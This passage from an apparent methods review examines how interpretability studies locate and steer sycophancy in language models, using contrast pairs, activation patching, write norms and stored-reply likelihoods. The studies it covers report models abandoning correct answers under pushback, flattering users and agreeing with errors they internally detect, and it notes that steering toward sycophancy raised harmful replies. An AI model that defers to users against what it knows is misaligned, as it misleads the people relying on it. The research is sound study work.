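Ablation, which here means setting a head's output to zero, also removes whatever else the head does. Ablating a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy with the opinion prompt by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy with the plain prompt by at most 6. Ablating a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of plain accuracy. Because of the screening, accuracy starts at 0% with an opinion and 100% without one, so any disruption can only raise the first figure and lower the second. General damage does not explain the result, however, because a model reduced to guessing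 would score about 25% on both prompts. Every opinion in the test was wrong, so a model that ignored the user's opinion completely would get a perfect score.

The label swap controls for answering, but the opinion prompt also differs from the plain one by mentioning a letter, asserting that it is correct and attributing the claim to the user. Yao and colleagues separated some of these differences by adding sentences such as "One of the listed options is B", which mentions a letter without endorsing it. The resulting shift toward B ranged from half as large to just as large as the shift caused by a professor's statement that the answer was B. Part of what the metric counts as deference may therefore be a response to seeing the letter.

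Chen and colleagues also compared the chat version of Llama with the base version. The base model has no chat format, so in both models they replaced the user's opinion with the plain assertion "The answer is (B)". Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both models, though the chat model's ten had an average effect of 0.116 in the chat model and only 0.051 in the base model. If these are the same opinion heads, as Chen and colleagues assume, they carry asserted answers whether or not a user asserts them.

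### Changing the format

A metric based on option letters might only pick out heads that copy letters. Chen and colleagues repeated the patching in four other formats and compared the early heads' effects with their effects in the original format.

| Format | Correlation with original | Shared heads in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia questions, no letters | 0.85 | 8 |
| Two-turn dialogue: user rejects the answer and names another | 0.73 | 8 |
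| User describes the answer without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
| Two-turn dialogue: user only asks "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

For the trivia questions, the metric compares the first tokens of the correct and wrong answers. In the description format, the user might call hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", and the researchers checked that the description shared no content words with the option. The high correlation in that format is good evidence against copying, and it also makes priming less likely, since the letter never appears in the opinion. But a description still draws attention to one option. Including a sentence that describes hydrogen without endorsing it would test whether this attention alone shifts the answer.

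The first three rows are convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's terms, and they come from interventions, which an attribution study needs. But the methods are not very independent, since they all use a logit difference and the same kind of contrast pair.

Agreement drops from 0.73 to 0.27 in the last row. The dialogue format alone cannot explain the drop, since both prompts are dialogues that open with "I don't think that's right". One continues with "I believe the answer is (B)" and the other with "Are you sure?". Some heads had negative effects when the user named an answer and positive effects when the user only expressed doubt. Mistral showed a similar drop, while Gemma changed its answer after "Are you sure?" on only 12 questions, too few to analyse.

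Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress the original answer, because several of them strongly encode the correct answer after the challenge. This evidence is indirect, since a head that encodes an answer could instead promote it. The metric can't confirm suppression either, because it doesn't show which of the two logits changed. Recording the logits separately would test the suggestion directly.

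Yao and colleagues found a related split when they followed models through training. Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and for most kinds of speaker and wording, the order from most to least deference was the same as in their chat versions. But the base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every chat version tested gave in more often than its base model at equal levels of certainty.

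The two studies disagree about dialogue in which the user names an alternative. It resembles a single prompt with an opinion by Chen and colleagues' measure, but Yao and colleagues found that models behaved very differently in the two settings. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is X" on 12% to 52% of questions when it came before the question, but on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. When the statement came as a reply, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both studies tested, gave up nearly all of even its most firmly held answers.

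Both results can be right, because the normalized effect is divided by the total change in the metric. It therefore measures each head's share of the user's influence, not the size of that influence. If the influence doubled and every head kept its share, the normalized effects would still correlate perfectly between formats. Comparing the unnormalized effects would show whether the same heads have larger effects in dialogue.

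### How selection shapes the sample

An answer switches only if the user's influence exceeds the model's lead for its own answer. Yao and colleagues express this with two quantities, the gap and the push:

$$\text{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(w)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\text{gap}_s,$$

where $\text{gap}_0$ is the lead without a suggestion and $\text{gap}_s$ the lead with it. The answer can switch to *w* only if the push is at least as large as $\text{gap}_0$. Since the gap is a logit difference, the push is also the denominator of Chen and colleagues' normalized effect.

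Suppose the correct answer leads wrong answer B by 1 and wrong answer C by 6, and a user who suggests either one reduces that lead by 3. The model switches to B (1 − 3 = −2) but not to C (6 − 3 = 3), although the user's influence was equal. Chen and colleagues' procedure would keep B as the sycophantic answer. It selects for strong user influence, but also for wrong answers that the model already rated close to the correct one. The trivia questions have the same bias, because their wrong answer is the model's own next-best guess.

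The size of the lead probably matters a good deal. When Yao and colleagues divided questions into fifths by lead, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three within a model, while the lead grew several-fold and the switch rate fell steeply. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, so chat models switched less often than their base versions in response to a single prompt, even though they were no harder to influence. A low switch rate can therefore simply reflect high confidence, which also makes a model's wrong answers harder to correct.

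In Llama, 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three screens also passed the fourth, meaning that at least one of three wrong opinions could make the model switch its answer. If one wrong option were picked at random for each question, the switch rate would be between 10.9% and 32.8%. It would be 10.9% if only one option worked on each question that passed the fourth screen, and 32.8% if all three did.

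The attribution map describes only these questions. On the other two thirds, the opinion heads may carry the user's answer just as strongly but fail to overcome a larger lead for the model's original answer, or something else may block them. Those cases would show how a model resists a user. The metric can include them because the logit difference exists whether or not the answer switches, and Yao and colleagues found that every kind of suggestion moved models toward the named option on average. The normalized effect becomes unstable when the push is tiny, but researchers can avoid this by summing the effects across questions before dividing.

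### Kinds of sycophancy

Switching to the user's answer is one of several behaviours that researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured four in early chat assistants: following the user's stated belief, dropping correct answers when challenged, praising a text more if the user likes it, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, but this figure doesn't measure switching, because an assistant can apologise without giving a new answer.

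Flattery needs a separate measure. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed trait directions for sycophantic agreement and for exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant". The two directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.2), and steering along one hardly changed the other behaviour. The low similarity alone is weak evidence that the behaviours are separate, because the researchers inserted praise into replies regardless of whether those replies agreed with the user, but the steering result is more convincing. If it holds generally, an attention head that affects answer switching may have no effect on flattery.

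In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the term to social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. Requests for advice often have no correct answer for a model to abandon, so they had a judge model label replies and compared the rates with those of human advisers. On average, 11 models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats praise and social sycophancy as the same tendency to flatter, expressed with different degrees of openness.

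| Kind | Behaviour | Covered by switching to a named answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | follows the user's belief about a fact | yes, if the user names a wrong answer |
| "Are you sure?" | drops a correct answer when challenged | no, and the heads largely differ |
| Feedback | rates a text by whether the user likes it | no |
| Mimicry | repeats the user's mistake in passing | no |
| Praise | compliments the user excessively | no |
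| Validation | endorses the user's feelings | no |
| Indirectness | hedges instead of giving clear advice | no |
| Framing | accepts a doubtful premise | no |
| Moral | sides with whoever tells the story | no |

Cheng and colleagues tested moral sycophancy with conflicts from an online forum. They also wrote each conflict from the other party's point of view, and had the model answer only "YTA" (at fault) or "NTA" (not at fault). Models cleared both parties in 48% of cases. A sycophantic model gives the same verdict in both runs, whereas in Chen and colleagues' design it changes its answer. Patching between the two versions of a story would therefore leave the most sycophantic models with a denominator close to zero, even though the two fixed answers seem to suit a logit difference.

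There is still a strong case for counting answer switching as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours, and the researchers rated changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after pushback as the most sycophantic. It is also the most studied kind. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models that openly give up a correct position in favour of a user's error, while only one dealt with subtler deference to a user's abilities or status. A model that shows more of one kind of sycophancy does not necessarily show more of another. SycEval, a benchmark of factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) also concludes that differing conceptions of sycophancy make studies hard to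 compare. Rating scales such as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cover more of these behaviours, but they need a finished reply to rate.

Agreement may have several causes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed a model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A judge model identified the type of agreement from the reply only 57.8% of the time, while a linear classifier separated the types perfectly from the model's activations. But the activations also reflect the different instructions, which could make the types easy to separate regardless of how the model uses those instructions. A classifier still reached 96.7% when situations written to create each kind of pressure replaced the instructions, but those texts differed too. Patching between two runs with the same question and wrong answer but different kinds of pressure would show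 whether different heads produce the switch.

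## Telling sycophancy apart from lying and from plain agreement

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model agrees. The model may have missed the error, may have noticed it and agreed anyway, or may tend to agree with nearly everything. The reply looks the same in each case, so an attribution study can tell these possibilities apart only through its contrast pair, and the choice of pair determines which of them the study measures as sycophancy.

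*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tested whether models detect the errors they agree with. If they do, the components that respond to a user's mistake should also respond to false statements in general.

### Wrong opinions against correct ones

Pandey compared four tasks, each with its own contrast.

| Task | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | user states a wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?" | same, with the correct answer |
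| Factual lying | model judges a false statement | model judges a true statement |
| Instructed lying | prompt tells the model to assert a wrong answer | prompt tells the model to answer truthfully |
| Opinion | agreement with a contested claim, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza | disagreement with it |

Pandey uses "factual lying" for an internal signal that separates false statements from true ones. The model does not lie in this case, and having such a signal is much less than deception.

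To find the important attention heads, Pandey averaged each head's output at the last token of the prompt over each side, and took the length of the difference:

$$w_h=\lVert W_O^{h}\,(\bar v_h^{+}-\bar v_h^{-})\rVert .$$

Here $\bar v_h^{+}$ and $\bar v_h^{-}$ are the head's average value vectors on the two sides, and $W_O^{h}$ is the matrix that writes them into the residual stream. This write norm measures how much a head's output changes, not whether the change affects the reply. In a model with *N* heads, Pandey took the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads for each task (rounded up) and counted how many appeared on both lists, where about one would be expected by chance.

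Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, sycophancy and factual lying shared 40% to 87% of their top attention heads, with a median of 67%. Gemma-2-2B had the highest overlap, at 13 of 15 heads. Setting the output of those 13 heads to zero raised the model's sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that models register the error and agree anyway.

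### Truth or deference

Pandey's two sycophancy prompts both contain a user's opinion and differ only in whether it is true. A head that carries the user's answer regardless of its truth behaves similarly on both prompts, so comparing them largely misses it. Chen and colleagues therefore object that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. They instead compare a prompt containing a wrong opinion with one containing no opinion, which can detect such opinion heads.

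Pandey's contrast also does not depend on what the model replies. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with only 3.5% of wrong opinions, so its "sycophancy" contrast mostly compares correcting a user with confirming what the user said. This affects one of Pandey's main claims, that training hides the shared circuit without removing it. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. If the heads only distinguish true claims from false ones, we have little reason to expect training against sycophancy to change them.

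Pandey's controls don't rule out Chen and colleagues' objection. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with another factual task that required judging correctness, Gemma's overlap stayed at 13 of 15. When the task did not require this judgement, the overlap fell to 5 of 15. The drop shows that the same heads do not top every list, but it also fits the objection, because the overlapping tasks all involve judging correctness.

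The opinion task supports the same conclusion. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual-correctness direction (absolute cosine similarity below 0.14), whereas the sycophancy and lying directions were clearly aligned. Pandey infers that the same heads write different content for different tasks, so they do not carry one general truth signal. But agreeing with a user when there is no right answer is a fairly pure case of deference. If Pandey's sycophancy direction represented deference, it should resemble the opinion direction at least as much as the factual-correctness direction.

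The silencing experiment answers the objection better, since a model that had lost its ability to detect errors should also judge statements worse. However, the effect varies between models. Silencing the shared heads lowered the sycophancy rate in Qwen3-8B from 100% to 39%, but raised it in Gemma. The Gemma result is also hard to interpret, because sycophancy rose from 32% in the intact model to 58% when Pandey disabled all the heads and restored only two of the shared ones.

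One possible explanation is that the heads affect the balance between "yes" and "no". In both tasks, the expected answer changes with the truth. A wrong opinion calls for "no" and a correct one for "yes", just as a false statement calls for "False" and a true one for "True". In Gemma, one end of the shared direction promotes words such as "neither" and "none", and the other promotes "yup" and "agreed". Heads that turn a judgement into approval or rejection would score highly on both tasks. Asking "Am I wrong?" in half of the prompts would separate truth from the expected answer, because it reverses the answer without changing whether the opinion is true.

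### How much overlap comes from the method

Pandey's rankings of heads for sycophancy and factual lying use the same token position and the same importance score. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this compares two traits by one method, so some of the agreement may come from the method. Pandey also ranked heads by activation patching in three models, which allows a partial check. The table gives correlations between the scores of all heads, with rank correlations in the first column.

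| Model | Sycophancy and lying, both by write norm | Sycophancy and lying, both by patching | Same task, write norm and patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.53–0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.41–0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

With one exception, scores for two tasks under one method agree more closely than scores for one task under two methods. This alone doesn't refute Pandey, because tasks that share a mechanism should have similar scores under any method. The choice of method should then have little effect on how much the tasks overlap, but in Llama-3.1-8B they share 21 of their top 32 heads by write norm and only 3 of their top 15 by patching. The patching overlap is more than chance, though far from the same set of heads. Comparing the patching scores for sycophancy with the write norms for lying would show how much agreement remains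 when both the task and the method differ.

Almost any two tasks would share some heads, because certain heads are active in most tasks. Gemma's tasks shared 5 of 15 heads without a correctness judgement, which gives a rough estimate of this background overlap and leaves about eight of the original 13 shared heads to explain. Instructed lying, whose prompts look quite different, shared 6 of 15 heads with sycophancy in Gemma, hardly more than the background. Across seven models, the overlap between instructed lying and sycophancy ranged from 25% to 74%.

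Pandey found a similar background overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features. In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy and factual lying shared 41 of their top 100 features. Sycophancy and a task of judging whether film reviews are positive still shared 24. Pandey therefore describes the shared features as serving evaluation in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness.

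The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from patching individual connections, which, unlike comparing write norms, measures causal effects. In Gemma, the effects of 275 edges on sycophancy and on factual lying correlated at 0.993, and Pandey found similar correlations in Phi-4, a model from another company. But heads that produce answers can also have similar effects in different tasks, as the late heads in Chen and colleagues' study did with and without a user's opinion. A few very influential edges can also dominate such a correlation, and in Gemma, edges from shared heads affected factual lying 355 times as much, on average, as edges from other heads.

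### Labels based on the model's reply

A contrast can instead depend on whether the model gives in to the user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science questions alone, then again with an invented user's biography and preferred answer. They compared replies where the model switched to the user's answer with replies where it kept its original one. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to separate true from false statements, then applied them to these replies. The probes hardly detected sycophancy in Llama's chat models, with an AUROC of 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B, where 0.5 is chance.

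Pandey's probes transferred much better. They were trained to separate wrong from correct opinions, and when tested on false and true statements they reached 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The difference in labels is a likelier reason for the better transfer than the one Pandey gives. Pandey's labels record whether the user is wrong, which is close to whether a statement is false, while Ying and colleagues' labels record how the model responded. The two studies also used different models and read activations at different tokens. Pandey suggests that ordinary probes pick up details of one task, while a difference in means isolates what the tasks share. This does not fit well, because the probes behind Pandey's scores were themselves logistic regressions on the whole residual stream.

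*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) also reports limited overlap between a direction for giving in to doubt and known truth directions. Pandey attributes this to differences in prompt format. Two directions may still share something even when transfer between them is weak. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, it worked well on all of them.

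Pandey's best evidence that models register errors comes from Qwen3-8B. The model agreed with every wrong opinion in the test, yet the probe trained on its activations ranked false statements above true ones 85% of the time. Its activations therefore contained information about the error. It is less clear whether the model overrode this information or never used it, because its own true-or-false verdicts were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

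### Agreement with true statements

A direction meant to capture sycophancy may capture agreement of any kind. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by presenting both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, the user thinks the Earth is flat in one conversation and round in another. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in casual conversation and to start with yes or no.

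Testing both sides of a question changes which replies look sycophantic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but mostly rejected the reverse, so it had a stable preference. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, which Buchan classified as sycophantic.

Buchan then subtracted the average activations before agreeing replies from those before disagreeing replies, and added the resulting direction to the activations while the model ran. Agreement fell on the sycophantic topics, as intended, but it also fell by 20% on true statements such as "the Earth is round". A test with only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model hardly ever agreed with those even without the added direction.

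Steering cut agreement by 89% on sycophantic topics, from a starting rate of 93%, but by only 14% on true statements with a similar starting rate (96%). Buchan takes this as evidence against a uniform push toward disagreement. But items with similar rates can have very different log-odds. In an invented example, a push that lowers the log-odds of agreement by 5 takes a topic from 93% to about 8%, but a statement from 99.9% to only 87%. With 20 replies per item, a statement at 99.9% will usually show 100% agreement. Measuring the log-odds of "yes" directly would show whether the push differs between the two kinds of agreement or only the model's initial certainty does.

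The side effect also depends on the prompt. At half the steering strength, agreement with true statements fell by 3% in the friendly conversation, but it fell from 100% to 70% with a neutral prompt. Without steering, the neutral prompt reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%.

The same check would help interpret Pandey's silencing experiment. If Gemma with the 13 heads silenced also agrees more often with correct opinions, it has become more likely to agree in general. If it agrees more often only with wrong opinions, the evidence that silencing specifically affects deference is much stronger.

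Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophancy can be separated from agreement when the labels distinguish them. Using only questions whose answers the model knew, they computed one direction for agreeing with false claims and another for agreeing with true ones. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). Steering along the sycophantic direction changed agreement with false claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed no other measured behaviour by more than about one point on average. A direction that only promoted false answers would also have made the model reject true claims, so this is good evidence that the direction is more specific than falsehood.

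Buchan's direction came from layer 8 of 32, and its labels did not separate sycophantic agreement from plain agreement, which may explain why the direction affected both. Buchan did find that the two occupied different regions of activation space at that layer. However, the topics used for sycophantic agreement were mostly matters of taste and those used for plain agreement were mostly matters of fact, so the regions may reflect subject matter.

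Prompting can have the same side effect as steering. *SWAY* (2026) reports that an instruction to avoid sycophancy made two Claude models more likely to disagree with the user, but made Llama more likely to agree.

These studies all use the word "sycophancy", but their contrasts pick out different things.

| Study | What differs between the two sides | What the result may describe |
|---|---|---|
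| Pandey | whether the user's opinion is true | detecting errors, or answering "no" |
| Chen and colleagues | whether the user states a wrong opinion | carrying the user's answer |
| Ying and colleagues | whether the model adopts the user's answer | giving in |
| Buchan | whether the model agrees | agreement of any kind |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | agreement with false claims against other replies | agreeing with errors |

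Heads found with different contrasts can have opposite effects on sycophancy. Silencing Chen and colleagues' opinion heads made Llama-3.1-8B less sycophantic, while silencing Pandey's shared heads made Gemma-2-2B more so. Calling either set "the sycophancy heads" would hide this difference, since Chen and colleagues' heads seem to bring in the user's answer and Pandey's seem to help resist it. Different contrasts could still lead to one mechanism if sycophancy is a unified trait. Researchers can test this by finding heads with one contrast and measuring their effects with another in the same model.

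### Effects on refusal

Refusing a request and contradicting a user both deny people what they want, so a change aimed at sycophancy might also affect refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that sycophancy directions point partly against the refusal direction, and that steering toward sycophancy generally made harmful replies more common. Buchan suggests that a direction for disagreement could activate refusal by accident.

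A model can become less sycophantic without refusing more harmful requests. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, trained three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic replies while adding a sycophancy feature to their activations. The feature already pushed the models toward such replies, so their weights had less to learn, and once the feature was removed, the models were less sycophantic than after ordinary training on the same replies. In the largest model, sycophancy was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary training, but refusal of plainly worded harmful requests was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest, sycophancy was 43 points lower, and refusal was also lower, by 7.1 points. Adding random features sometimes improved refusal as much as adding the sycophancy feature did.

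The results differed when the request ended with an appeal to trust, praise or disappointment that urged the model to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic replies had made models refuse these requests 8 to 28 points less often. Selected versions trained with the added feature refused them 14.5 to 26.4 points more often than the ordinarily trained models. Wang and colleagues chose some of these versions after exploratory changes to the training, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

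Their contrast already included refusal, because one of the seven kinds of request they used to find the feature was harmful requests, where the sycophantic reply complies and the independent one refuses. This makes it more surprising that the effect on plainly worded requests was weak, and less surprising that there was a recovery under pressure. A dual-stance version of the test would also attach the same appeals to harmless requests. If the retrained models declined those more often too, they would have become less compliant in general rather than better at refusing harmful requests.

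## Long replies measured by the likelihood of two stored texts

A review of a poem can be too flattering without containing any particular word. To measure a behaviour like this, researchers can store two complete replies, one with the trait and one without, and calculate the probability the model assigns to each before and after a patch. This avoids having to decide in advance which words express the trait.

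### The probability of a whole reply

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it would never write. The researcher feeds it the prompt followed by a stored reply and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. This procedure is called teacher forcing. For a prompt *x* and a reply *r* of *T* tokens,

$$\log P(r\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(r_t\mid x,r_{<t}),$$

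where $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. Subtracting this sum for one reply from the sum for another gives the log-odds between the two texts, as if no other reply were possible. With one-token replies it is the ordinary logit difference. It is also differentiable, so gradient-based attribution works.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) applies this metric to models that read values off bar charts. A number can take several tokens, and the right and wrong numbers may begin with the same one, so comparing only the first token may not distinguish them. The metric fits this task well because the model only has to give the right number. It fits refusals and flattering reviews less well because they can be worded in many ways, and the stored text is only one of them.

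Teacher forcing also removes a source of noise. If a model writes a new reply after each patch, the replies may differ partly by chance. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a fixed answer for this reason.

### Generative Causal Mediation

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) used stored replies to find attention heads for three behaviours. For each behaviour, they built 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one word.

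| Behaviour | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt | Stored replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | how to plant a flower | how to plant a bomb | help; refusal |
| Sycophancy | "I love this haiku", with a request for a critique | "I hate this haiku", with the same request | praise; criticism |
| Verse | a question, to answer in prose | the same question, to answer in verse | prose; verse |

Three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters answered the prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers then ran each original prompt again, replaced one head's output with its value from the contrasting prompt, and computed

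$$S=\log P_{\text{patched}}(r_{\text{contrast}}\mid x_{\text{orig}})-\log P_{\text{patched}}(r_{\text{orig}}\mid x_{\text{orig}}).$$

They did not subtract the unpatched value of this difference. That value is the same for every head, so leaving it in does not affect the ranking. But a head that does nothing still gets that value as its score, so *S* is not an effect size.

To test the rankings, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the top-ranked heads and had the models write new replies to the same prompts. They varied the share of heads from 1% to 100% and tried ten steering strengths. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the intended change, relevance and fluency. The table gives the average success rate over all models, behaviours and settings.

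| How the researchers ranked the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting each head to zero | 0.26 |

These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time, except for refusal in one model. Attribution patching did as well as exact patching, perhaps because choosing a group of heads to steer requires less precision than estimating each head's effect.

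The advantage over random heads is real but moderate. The reported significance tests overstate its certainty because they treat 3,240 combinations of settings as separate observations, even though all come from three models and the same 150 pairs of prompts.

### Praising and criticizing a haiku

The sycophancy results give two reasons for doubt. Steering a randomly chosen 3% of the heads gave a 100% success rate. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied their best methods to new sycophancy prompts, only 10% to 30% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse.

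If steering also works with random heads, its success does not confirm that the ranking found the right ones. In SOLAR-10.7B, steering along a difference in means had an average success rate of 0.79 with heads selected by patching and 0.60 with random heads. For verse, the rates were 0.46 and 0.13, which is much better evidence that the choice of heads matters. For some models and behaviours, steering every head at once worked as well as steering a selection.

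The contrast may explain why sycophancy was so easy to steer. A sycophantic model praises the haiku if the user loves it and criticizes it if the user hates it, so both stored replies side with the user. The metric rises when the model becomes more critical, whether or not it has become less influenced by the user's opinion. Patching in activations from the "hate" prompt may make the model act as though the user hated the haiku, in which case it would still be deferring to the user, but to an opinion the user does not hold.

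The judge could not detect this because it rated only whether the reply after steering offered more suggestions or pointed out more flaws than the reply before. A model that harshly criticized every poem would have scored perfectly. If the heads carry general negativity, many of them probably carry some of it, which would explain why random selections of heads worked.

The low transfer also fits this explanation. In the new prompts, experts state opinions about language technology, and a reply can be more negative in tone without disagreeing with them. But the researchers seem to have kept the same question about flaws, which suits a poem better than an opinion, so some of the drop may come from the scoring.

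Steering the model on the "I hate this haiku" prompts would help show whether it becomes less sycophantic or more negative. A less sycophantic model should become kinder about the poem, closer to what it writes when the user gives no opinion, while a more negative model should stay as harsh or become harsher. The heads could still be worth studying if they carry the user's opinion, as Chen and colleagues' opinion heads seem to, but the metric would need a different name.

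### How length changes the result

A sum of token log probabilities has more terms for a longer reply. Suppose the stored criticism has 80 tokens and the stored praise has 40. A patch raises the average log probability per token by 0.010 in the criticism and 0.015 in the praise.

| | Criticism (80 tokens) | Praise (40 tokens) | Change in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
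| Mean per token | +0.010 | +0.015 | −0.005 |

The head promotes criticism according to the summed metric but praise according to the per-token mean. Both calculations are correct. The sum measures the odds of the exact critical text against the exact praising text, which have risen by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. The mean compares how well the patched model predicts a typical token of each text, so a longer reply does not get more weight.

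Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use the sum, while *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) divides by the number of tokens when it scores answer options longer than one token. If all stored replies have the same length, the choice does not affect the ranking of heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their replies as about 128 tokens long, which limits the problem, though one published example, a definition of sorrow, has only 31 words.

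Dividing by length causes a different problem when the trait appears in only part of the reply. Suppose patching a head adds 2 to the log probability of a refusal's opening words and changes nothing after them. The per-token effect is 0.1 if the stored refusal has 20 tokens and 0.02 if it has 100, so the head looks one-fifth as important just because the apology is longer. *What Drives Representation Steering?* offers some evidence that refusal is concentrated in the opening words. Steering vectors trained on only the first 64 tokens of 512-token replies worked significantly better than vectors trained on the full replies, probably because models usually refuse early.

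A poem, by contrast, has to stay in verse to the end, so scoring only the opening would discard much of the signal. For traits without such a clear pattern, researchers can rank the heads once by the sum and once by the mean, and put more trust in those that rank highly on both.

### Words unrelated to the trait

Normalizing for length still weights every token equally, whether or not it relates to the trait. Suppose ten tokens in a 120-token reply express criticism. Patch A adds 0.3 to the log probability of each of those ten, for a total of 3. Patch B only makes the reply's general style more likely, adding 0.05 to the log probability of each of the 120 tokens, for a total of 6. Patch B scores twice as high, even after both totals are divided by 120.

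The refusal pairs are especially prone to this problem. A reply about planting flowers is likely to mention soil and seeds, while a refusal to help with a bomb may mention explosives or violence. A head that passes on the topic of the request would make the second text more likely even if it did not affect whether the model refuses. The haiku pairs are less prone to it because both replies are about the same poem.

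Comparing two replies to the same prompt avoids differences between prompts. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this with a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. They collected 148 pairs of replies, each with one appropriate and one undesirable reply, and used gradients to estimate how much each internal feature raised the probability of the undesirable reply relative to the appropriate one. They repeated the analysis with 35 pairs from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information.

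The same feature ranked first in both analyses. It promoted tokens such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced provocative, aggressive text. It was also the most effective feature for steering, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Attribution had therefore identified a feature that influences both behaviours, but the feature looks more like an over-the-top tone than a tendency to validate people.

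This tone may lead both models into bad behaviour. Alternatively, the undesirable replies in both sets may happen to be more dramatic, so that steering toward drama also makes the rest of their content more likely. Pairs of equally dramatic replies, only one of which endorses the user's belief, would distinguish these explanations and provide what Campbell and Fiske call discriminant evidence.

### Replies that the patched model would not write

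A large change in the likelihood of a stored text can leave what the model writes unchanged. In an invented example, the stored praise has a log probability of −40 on the "love" prompt and the stored criticism has −150, so the metric is −110. A patch that raises the metric by 10 multiplies the odds of the criticism by about 22,000, but the praise is still $e^{100}$ times more probable. Habibi and colleagues' metric for "I can't" had the same weakness at very low probabilities. Such a patch may still matter in combination with others, but we can't tell that from its score alone.

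The metric can also miss a change that does occur. The probability that the model criticizes the poem is a sum over all possible critical replies:

$$P(\text{critical}\mid x)=\sum_{r\ \text{critical}}P(r\mid x).$$

The metric measures one term of this sum. If the stored criticism opens with the imagery but a patch leads the model to open with a complaint about the second line, the sum can rise even as the stored text becomes less likely. Storing several differently worded replies for each side would reduce this risk.

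Damage to the model can look like success, as it can with a logit difference, because the original reply is what the model generates by default for the prompt and usually has more probability to lose than the other text. A head that the model needs for any fluent text would therefore score highly, which may be one reason why Sankaranarayanan and colleagues got a ranking no better than chance when they set heads to zero.

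Teacher forcing also supplies the earlier words of the reply. Once the text contains "I'm sorry, but I", most chat models will continue with a refusal, with or without a patch. The probabilities of later tokens then depend mostly on the preceding words, and a head gets credit mainly for its effect on the opening. Similarly, after several critical sentences in a long critique, another one is likely regardless of the patch.

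Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using stored replies that the model itself sampled, because they want to know which features caused a reply, and a feature cannot have caused text that the model didn't write. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues only partly meet this condition, because the model wrote both replies but wrote the contrasting one for a different prompt.

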